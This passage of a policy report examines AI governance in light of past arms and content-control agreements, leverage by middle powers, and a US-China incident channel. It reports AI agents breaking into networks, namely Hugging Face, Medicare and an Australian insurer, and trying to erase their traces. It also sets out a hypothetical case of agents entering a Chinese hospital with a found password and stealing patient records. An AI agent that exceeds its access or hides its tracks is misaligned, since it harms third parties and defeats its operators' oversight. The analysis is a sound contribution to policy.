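Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Researchers recorded 3,678 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2014, and 6,929 in 2025. About half of those in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. In Syria, people are returning to homes on land that the warring parties mined years ago, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties can therefore rise long after a government has stopped laying mines, even if the treaty works perfectly.

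A more basic doubt about the treaty's effect is that countries with no use for mines found it easiest to sign. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tested the effect in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, using data up to 2009 on countries where the organisation Geneva Call asks armed groups to give up mines too. A simple comparison suggested that governments in the treaty were more likely to refrain from using mines, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the rebels had signed a commitment to give them up. Geneva Call works mainly where armed groups use mines, so these are hard cases, and the result doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere. It also doesn't cover the destruction of stocks. But it is a good reason not to credit the treaty with the whole decline in use.

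Five countries near Russia have recently withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and the withdrawals took effect six months later (Human Rights Watch, 2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members. The five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Poland wants almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland left the treaty months before its president launched the Call for Control. A government can sincerely want limits on one weapon and still drop its limits on another when it feels threatened, and it might drop limits on AI for the same reason.

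Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the treaty delays a withdrawal by a country at war until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. The rule kept Ukraine a member on paper, but it has since produced new mines, including some delivered by drones, and used them against Russia, which had never accepted the ban. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined recently despite the fighting there.

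### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, but in the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, including 1.2 million that its software blocked during upload. Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and Macron launched the Christchurch Call in Paris with 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content and companies promised to stop its spread, both while respecting free expression. The Call was a political commitment with no penalties.

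President Trump's government declined to join the Christchurch Call, partly over free speech concerns, but President Biden's joined in May 2021. China and Russia never joined. Sites where extremists swap violent videos, such as the message board 4chan, also stayed out. Their absence was a bigger problem than a government's, because someone can save a copy of a video there and upload it again anywhere.

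The Call's most practical result is a procedure for the first hours after an attack. It operates through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 and which became an independent organisation with its own staff after the Call. When an attacker broadcasts a killing, the Forum alerts its member companies, and they add digital fingerprints of the video, known as hashes, to a shared database. Each company's software can then recognise copies without anyone having to share the video. Governments developed a parallel protocol so that officials and companies would know whom to contact.

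The Forum first used its protocol in October 2019, when a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The protocol faced a harder test in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch, whose owner Amazon is a member of the Call, cut off his broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on a smaller site, Streamable, had more than three million views before the site removed it. That October, investigators for New York's attorney general reported that the gunman had become radicalised on 4chan and that the Christchurch video, which predated the protocol, had inspired him.

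Outside investigators have looked more closely at attacks like this than at the Call itself. When New Zealand and France reviewed progress in 2021, they relied heavily on members' reports on their own work. This makes it hard to separate the Call's effect from that of other pressures. The companies were already sharing hashes before the attack. In April 2019, Australia passed a law that threatened executives with prison if their platforms failed to remove such videos quickly. A 2021 EU law, which France had pushed for, requires platforms to take down terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Still, Facebook tightened its rules on live video the day before the Call's launch in Paris, so the launch date probably had some influence.

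At home, Ardern's government banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the attack and later made it a crime to livestream such material. After resigning as prime minister in 2023, Ardern stayed on as New Zealand's special envoy for the Call. In 2024 the two governments handed the work to a new foundation, so the Call had staff to continue it after its best-known leader left office.

### What carries over to AI

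The nuclear summits and the mine ban changed the most. In both cases, leaders made promises about things their own governments controlled, such as uranium shipments and the destruction of stockpiles, and did not need a foreign company's agreement. This approach works only partly for AI. The 22 signatories of the September Call could each promise today to keep a human decision in every weapon launch, to buy only tested models for their ministries, or to make companies report incidents. But most of them have no frontier models, so a promise to delete dangerous ones would have no effect in their countries. The mine ban got rid of its members' mines even though the United States stayed out, but a ban on dangerous training would not stop any training runs if only countries without frontier companies joined.

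The Christchurch Call brought in the companies that held the technology, as the Paris Call does. This worked best where the companies' interests were close to the public's. No large platform wants to host a video of a massacre, and it loses little by removing one. Reporting a break-in by its own agent exposes a company to lawsuits and investigations, so companies have much less reason to volunteer such reports. Under a crisis protocol, the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still circulate the agents' technical traces so that other platforms could search for the same intruders, much as they search for a video's hash. Governments would probably need a law with a deadline to get reports from the company responsible.

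Countable promises also made a difference. Researchers could check whether a country still had a kilogram of uranium, and campaigners could ask how many mines it had destroyed. The danger of an AI model cannot be counted this way, and a model that passes one test may fail another. But governments can make countable promises about their own work, such as a date for a reporting law or the number of test results they will publish. The Paris Call's public repository would be a start if its signatories set a date for it. Independent researchers could then keep a yearly record like Landmine Monitor's. Landmine researchers can visit a hospital or a minefield without asking the manufacturer, but AI researchers would depend on companies for information about what happened inside a laboratory.

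Deadlines are the easiest feature to copy. Axworthy's deadline for the landmine treaty worked because he had a draft within weeks, a series of meetings and a voting rule that kept opponents from stalling. Officials could organise the same for an AI incident-reporting agreement, which would be useful to its members from the first day. The agreement would also need staff, because few results in AI are as permanent as a shipment of uranium. A company that deletes a model can train a replacement, and another copy can survive on a stolen drive, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous model would need checking for as long as anyone could rebuild it.

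## What a coalition can do without the United States and China

Governments can exchange reports of AI incidents whether or not the United States and China take part. Limits on frontier models are harder to set without those two countries, because nearly all the companies that build these models are American or Chinese. Some researchers think a coalition of other states could still impose such limits, because the companies need customers and equipment from those states.

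### What Washington and Beijing say

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed proposals for international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". According to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and said the same people were behind both. His other reason was the race with China. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported that he had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before and added that the United States was ahead and would stay there.

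The climate comparison is a weak argument, because it has no bearing on what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The race with China is a more serious reason, because if a limit held back American developers and Chinese ones evaded it, the United States would lose its lead and nobody would be safer. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raises a democratic objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that using foreign law to change American AI development bypasses American voters, and he expects that even a Democratic president would resist it. But an OpenAI agent got into Australians' health insurance portal, and Australians can't vote out the American officials who supervise the company.

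China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 15 September that no single country or company could find effective solutions, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). His colleague Mao Ning says major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). The ministry objects to American talk of a Chinese threat. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and described China's progress as a danger to US security, Guo answered that "threat narratives" would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

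China did not sign the September Call, which asks UN members to explore a new institution, and does not appear to have given a reason. It was already in touch with both governments that launched the Call. In July it had agreed with Finland, Norway, Denmark and Sweden to strengthen dialogue on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). China may have disliked the demand for mandatory outside testing, which would also apply to its own developers, but this is only a guess.

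### The argument for leverage

The case for pressure by middle powers, meaning states with real diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China, depends on four premises:

1. Members hold something that frontier developers need, such as customers, chip-making equipment, sites for data centres, energy or staff.
2. They can act together.
3. They can withstand retaliation.
4. Their pressure changes how companies develop frontier models and does not merely move the work elsewhere.

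At Bridgetown, Macron made a fairly mild proposal to tie market access to the Paris principles (dpa-AFX). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, went further in *Statement* (2026). He called on every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to shut out those that fail basic safety requirements.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most drastic plan. Members of its coalition would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and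 20% of its population. The plan aims to protect humanity from extinction, but threatening nuclear-armed states with force could itself start a war.

### Clubs and their penalties

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling studied groups in which everyone would benefit if all made a sacrifice, but each member would rather let the others make it. He used *k* for the smallest number of members who, by cooperating, would be better off than if nobody cooperated, even if no one else joined them.

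Suppose, for example, that joining an exchange of incident reports costs each government $10 million a year, and that each member's reports are worth $3 million a year to every other member. With four members, each government gets reports worth $9 million and loses $1 million. With five, each gets reports worth $12 million and gains $2 million, so *k* is five. Members can also withhold their reports from governments that send none, so that no government can benefit for free by staying out. By contrast, a promise not to train dangerous models has no useful *k* among countries without frontier developers, because the danger comes from developers in other countries.

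A club needs a penalty to change what outsiders do. William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed one for climate policy in 2015. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his model of 15 regions, voluntary agreements achieved very little because each region preferred to let the others pay. Even a small tariff made a large coalition stable, because joining cost an outsider less than paying the tariff.

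*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, recommending that democracies open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards and take "digital border measures" against uncertified agents. The proposal relies on access to the world's largest markets as leverage, so it would be much weaker without the United States.

Members of Nordhaus's club collect money from the tariff, which gives them a reason to keep charging it. A government in an AI club that bans a frontier model collects nothing, and its own hospitals and companies lose a tool they may depend on. Each member would therefore be tempted to make exceptions to the ban.

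### When a developer gives in

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in member countries. The members want independent experts to test its models before release, and will ban it if it refuses. Refusing puts $12.5 billion of annual revenue at risk. Losing those customers would save the developer some computing costs, say $5 billion, so a ban that holds would cost it $7.5 billion a year. The expected annual loss is $7.5 billion times the chance that the ban holds.

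| Members' demand | Annual cost of complying | Chance that the ban holds | Expected annual loss from refusing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of finished models | $0.5 billion | 80% | $6 billion | Complies |
| The same tests | $0.5 billion | 5% | About $0.4 billion | Refuses |
| A six-month delay before each release, for this developer alone | $10 billion | 80% | $6 billion | Leaves |
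| The same delay for all its main rivals | $3 billion | 80% | $6 billion | Complies |

In the second case, the developer refuses even a demand that would cost it little to meet, because it expects the members to back down. The long delay costs the developer a lot if rivals can take its customers worldwide in the meantime, and much less if the rivals have to wait too. However, a rival with few sales in member countries would have little reason to wait.

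The invented figures leave out two possibilities that would weaken the coalition's position. The developer's own government could forbid it to comply or threaten the members until they lift the ban, and the developer could sell a tested version in member countries and an untested one elsewhere.

### Customers, machines and sites

Italy has shown that one country's market can be enough to win small changes. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. These changes were easy to make and did little to alter how OpenAI built its next model.

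The EU has a much larger market and stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, and order companies to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. The strictest duties apply to the makers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

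A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, the usual maximum, would cost the hypothetical developer $1.5 billion, so losing the market would hurt it far more. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Leicht, who wrote before the powers took effect, doubts that the Commission will enforce anything really burdensome, because a developer can quickly call on the US government for help.

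Chip-making equipment is more powerful leverage in theory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands signed both leaders' calls. It has not let ASML ship any of these machines to China, and since September 2023 it has required export licences for some older types as well, but it did this under American pressure and in line with American policy. The machines would be harder to use as leverage against the United States, because ASML makes their light source in San Diego and Washington could stop production. An embargo would also hit chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea first, and the machines already there could keep running for some time, although they need Dutch parts and engineers.

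Data centres create dependence in both directions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which signed the September Call, had a large site for the American Stargate project under construction in Abu Dhabi in late 2025, according to a picture caption in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The UAE could threaten to cut off the site's electricity, but the site needs advanced American chips, which Washington can refuse to license. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Closing European sites would therefore not stop many training runs. Skilled staff are even harder to use as leverage, because engineers can emigrate. Customers are thus the most practical source of pressure.

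### Acting together

A coalition large enough to meet the 20% threshold in the most drastic plan would be hard to assemble. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output but has less than 6% of its people. Adding India would take the coalition past 20% on both measures. However, India stayed out of the September Call and, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability between countries. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, some of which would be giving up cheap AI services to reduce a danger that may seem remote.

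National laws are another way to judge whether governments are ready to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 382 provisions on subjects such as evaluation and incident reports in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from 19 countries and the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Eight jurisdictions had no provision requiring anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. These included Canada and the UAE, although the leaders of both countries had signed the September Call by the end of September.

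These results are current to 30 July 2026, so they don't include laws passed since the summer's incidents. They also measure rules on paper, and a regulator's guideline can sometimes change conduct without being law. Schwab and colleagues note that a bank is likely to follow guidance from its own supervisor, who can ask about it at the next visit. AI developers outside the country don't have that relationship with the regulator. For now, the signatories outside the EU have little legal basis for putting collective pressure on these developers.

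### Retaliation

The US government has already shown that it can cut foreign users off from American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Washington could respond to a middle-power coalition with conditions on chips and cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties, according to the article.

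Canada gave in to US trade pressure in June 2025. It planned to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, from 30 June. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against other countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. The European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September for favouring its own advertising services. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the EU could withstand pressure that Canada could not withstand alone.

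Under the most drastic plan, all members would impose each penalty at the same moment to spread the retaliation among them. But the United States could offer one government a tariff exemption for defecting. Leicht notes that a member would gain a great deal by defecting, and that the plan has no way for members to back down.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting …* argues that middle powers have leverage without confrontation, because the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China. Countries with valuable technology could trade their help for a share of the benefits, and the deal could include safety conditions. This would carry a lower risk of retaliation, but it would make the coalition's members partners in a race that many of them want to slow down.

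### Changing development or moving it

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product would cost too much. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes how the EU's large market and strict rules produce this effect, and criticises the idea that the effect makes European rules legitimate elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether the effect exists for AI.

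Schwab and colleagues give two opposing arguments about whether companies would follow EU safety rules elsewhere. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the full safety documents only for Europe, which costs little. The other is that most safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concern the model itself, so a developer would have to build a separate model to avoid them elsewhere. The second argument is stronger for measures applied during training than for safeguards added afterwards, such as filters that block certain requests, because a company can switch those safeguards off by country.

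Even a worldwide safety standard for products may miss some of the danger. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer could keep its most capable model for internal research, or release it in the United States first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, so a European ban on sales could have punished the company afterwards but would not have closed the test environment.

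A ban might have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their models for free. They may have little revenue in member countries to lose, and anyone can keep a copy of a model after a ban. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain. If members excluded American companies, some of their own businesses would probably switch to these models, which the coalition could control even less.

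Chip controls on China offer some evidence about whether other countries can slow a country's AI development. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China and have probably slowed its developers. Yet China still produces some of the world's strongest models and has a strong incentive to build its own chip-making machines. The United States supported these controls, so a coalition acting against it would probably have less effect.

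### Pax Silica

Several signatories of the September Call also belong to Pax Silica, a coalition with different aims. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and other inputs for AI. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined late because France initially objected, according to Brookings.

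In mid-November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The signatories promised to protect infrastructure and work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Australia, Singapore and the UAE had also signed the Call. A country can want both secure chips and tested models, but Pax Silica gives its members a more immediate reason to cooperate. They hope for more reliable supplies and closer ties with Washington, while the Call offers only a future institution to explore.

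Pax Silica may also become more exclusive. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported in August, that would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. The letter's immediate target appears to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the letter does not name China, and a future US government could apply the same wording to an AI safety coalition. Kazakhstan would be in the most difficult position, since it joined both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica and also signed the September Call.

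China has its own objection to Pax Silica. VOA reports that Mao Ning opposed closed and exclusive groupings when asked about the November declaration. This objection also gives middle powers a reason to keep a safety agreement open to every country that accepts its terms, including China.

### Less confrontational strategies

Much of the recent research recommends alternatives to economic pressure. One is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum argues that they could do this by pooling computing power, researchers and data, which would give them an alternative if Washington or Beijing cut them off. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The strategy depends on rich democracies paying such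 sums and agreeing on who controls the result. It would also add another competitor to the AI race.

Other proposals would spend less on catching up. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on industrial AI for systems such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care about who controls the technology. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likewise favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete to use frontier AI well in their governments and economies. All three approaches could make countries richer and less dependent, but they leave the safety of frontier training to others.

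How much risk a government should take depends partly on how it expects AI to develop. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the research behind the most drastic plan, assumes that access to AI capabilities will decide almost every geopolitical outcome and that a leader's advantage will keep growing once AI does most AI research. If so, a middle power that waits may lose its bargaining power permanently, and even a costly embargo could look reasonable. If followers can keep catching up, for example with open models, governments have more time and less reason to risk their economies.

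Middle powers can take several easier steps under either assumption. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Governments could also use the same tests as their neighbours, so that a developer would gain less by refusing one country's tests. The Tribune advises India to help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves. Other middle powers could do the same without threatening anyone.

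## Emergency communication between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, but it was not yet working in mid-November. Commentators compare it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline and the agreements that followed it are the best evidence of what such a channel can do.

### What a message can change

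On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US fleet sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet vessels nearby could see them heading for the war zone. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to help the Liberty. Without that message, Kosygin might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

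Direct contact also gives leaders more time to decide, because a government that expects an explanation within the hour has less reason to act on the first radar picture. Leaders can also use it to promise restraint. In October 2020, intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that none was coming.

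A hotline is most useful when both sides want to avoid a fight, since leaders can also use it to threaten or lie. Two days after the Liberty message, Kosygin used the hotline to warn of Soviet military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Afghanistan's government had asked for Soviet troops, and Carter publicly called this false.

### The Cold War agreements

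During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the following year. It used a teleprinter rather than a telephone so that both sides could translate and think before they answered. Three further agreements added reporting requirements.

| Agreement | Who communicates | What the parties had to report |
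|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Heads of government | Nothing; each side only had to deliver messages to its leader promptly |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Governments, by hotline if urgent | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on missile warning systems and interference with those systems, if they could lead to nuclear war; some planned missile launches |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Navies | Dangerous activities on the high seas, three to five days ahead; information on collisions and other incidents |
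| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | Offices in Washington and Moscow with staff on duty day and night | The missile launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already covered; later treaties added more |

The agreement on incidents at sea also changed how captains behaved. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

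A warning only helps if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the crews. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in an inbox for public tip-offs, a much less dangerous example of the same problem.

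### Unanswered calls

China has several times refused to talk when the Americans most wanted to. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew landed on Hainan, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach a senior Chinese official by phone. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call, his Chinese counterpart declined, and Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

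Beijing also suspends military contacts in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several series of military talks, including one on safety at sea. Some Chinese officials argue that a crisis line encourages American patrols close to China by making them less risky, much as a seat belt might encourage a speeding driver. Officials who hold this view have a coherent reason not to answer a call, and better equipment will not change that.

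At their September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel came out of talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate on trade. This could be an advantage, because China has been quicker to break off military contacts than economic ones. But it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the channel. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

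### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political commitment without verification, and it covered only the decision to launch, not AI that analyses warnings before that decision.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The summit produced a plan for AI talks in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Washington wanted those talks to cover cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported. On 20 September, after about eight hours of talks with He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism"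 for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reported.

In Washington that week, the leaders approved a channel, along with a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", short for its official term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". Bessent had proposed limiting the channel to incidents that affect national security, but neither passage does so.

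On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's statement but much more general.

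Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first wording would cover a drone that picks out a single truck, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes is involved in every decision without examining any of them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers more than the Lima statement did, but the evidence for it is weaker.

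The two sides also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) and the Straits Times report on the chip dispute. The incident channel had probably not opened. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese account mentioned an opening, and days before the summit VOA reported that the channel was not yet operational and that warnings still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

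### What counts as an AI incident

The White House announced the channel without defining an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the 1963 agreement did not define an incident either. It only provided a line for emergencies, and a leader can use such a line without a definition. A duty to notify the other side does require a definition, and the Americans and Soviets wrote one in 1971.

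An incident could be defined as an event in which AI causes serious harm, one in which an AI system enters the other country's networks against its operator's intentions, or one that the other side could mistake for an attack. The same event can count as an incident under one definition but not another.

| Event | Serious harm | Unintended entry | Could look like an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent like the one at Medicare opens non-public files in a rival's government portal | No | Yes | Yes |
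| Thieves steal an American model's weights | Not at first | No | Perhaps |
| A criminal uses a Chinese model to shut down an American hospital | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trading software causes a market crash | Yes | No | Perhaps |

The third definition best fits the purpose of the channel and is closest to the 1971 agreement, which required notice of certain events if they "could create a risk" of nuclear war. Its weakness is that the sender has to guess how a suspicious rival will interpret an event. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment can always decide that nobody would mistake the event for an attack.

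The governments could agree to report every unintended entry by an AI agent into a hospital, power grid, water system or military network, and decide for themselves whether to report other incidents. A short list like this would make it harder to excuse a failure to report. Neither country would have to disclose deliberate spying, which neither would agree to do. They would also need a lower-level contact for routine cases, because agents already cause too many incidents for leaders to call each other about every one.

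The channel is harder to apply to openly published models. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But if someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and its agents break into an American bank, Beijing may know nothing about it. The country where the agents are running would be better able to help, but it is not part of the channel.

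### Agents in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company's agents are collecting data on cancer treatment for a customer. A hospital in Chengdu blocks them, but one agent finds a working password in an old file online, and several of them get into the hospital's network. They copy patient records and overload a server, so the hospital has to postpone operations for a day.

The hospital would probably notice first. Its technicians would see records being sent to addresses at an American cloud provider and report this to the Chinese authorities, which have required fast reporting of serious cyber incidents since November 2025. The company might not know yet, as OpenAI took weeks to record the Medicare breach, and the White House would depend on the company to tell it. Bessent described a channel in which each country warns the other about its own models, but in this case Beijing would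 have to contact Washington first to ask about the incident.

It is unclear whom Beijing would ask. EconoTimes reports that the public statements do not specify who staffs the channel or what has to happen after an alert. He Lifeng's office could call Bessent's, but neither man runs a cyber security agency, and mid-afternoon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing. Permanent staff, like those at the 1987 centres, could find the right company and get an answer even when the ministers were asleep.

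A useful American answer would include the company's name, whether the agents were still running, and the times and addresses they had used, so that the hospital could compare them with its own records. The company's lawyers would want to say less, because every detail could help a plaintiff. The logs might also reveal what an unreleased model can do, which the US government would not want its main competitor to learn. China would also have reason to hold back, because describing exactly how it had detected the agents would teach American spies what to avoid.

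Beijing could doubt even a full answer from Washington. American intelligence agencies do break into Chinese networks, and China has publicly accused the National Security Agency of doing so. OpenAI has had a contract with the US Defense Department since 2025, so a Chinese analyst could suspect that a company like OpenAI was acting on government orders. AI agents that erase their traces, as some tried to do in the Hugging Face attack, behave much like spies. Washington would have similar doubts if the roles were reversed, and Bessent already says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyber attacks. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

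The most convincing thing Washington could do is get the company to stop the agents immediately, because the hospital could see for itself that the traffic had ended. Evidence that arrives within hours is also more believable than evidence that arrives after two months, because there has been less time to invent it. None of this would prove innocence, since a spy who had been caught would stop too, but Beijing would need only enough doubt to wait for more evidence before retaliating against an American network. If the same thing happened five times in a year, the explanation would be much harder to believe, however good the channel was.

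### A line for two countries

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. The White House would oppose one, and Kratsios wrote after the September summit that even dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. For now, the two governments will probably accept no more than a channel and some talks about testing. A channel is worth having even without a treaty, because it requires neither side to slow down.

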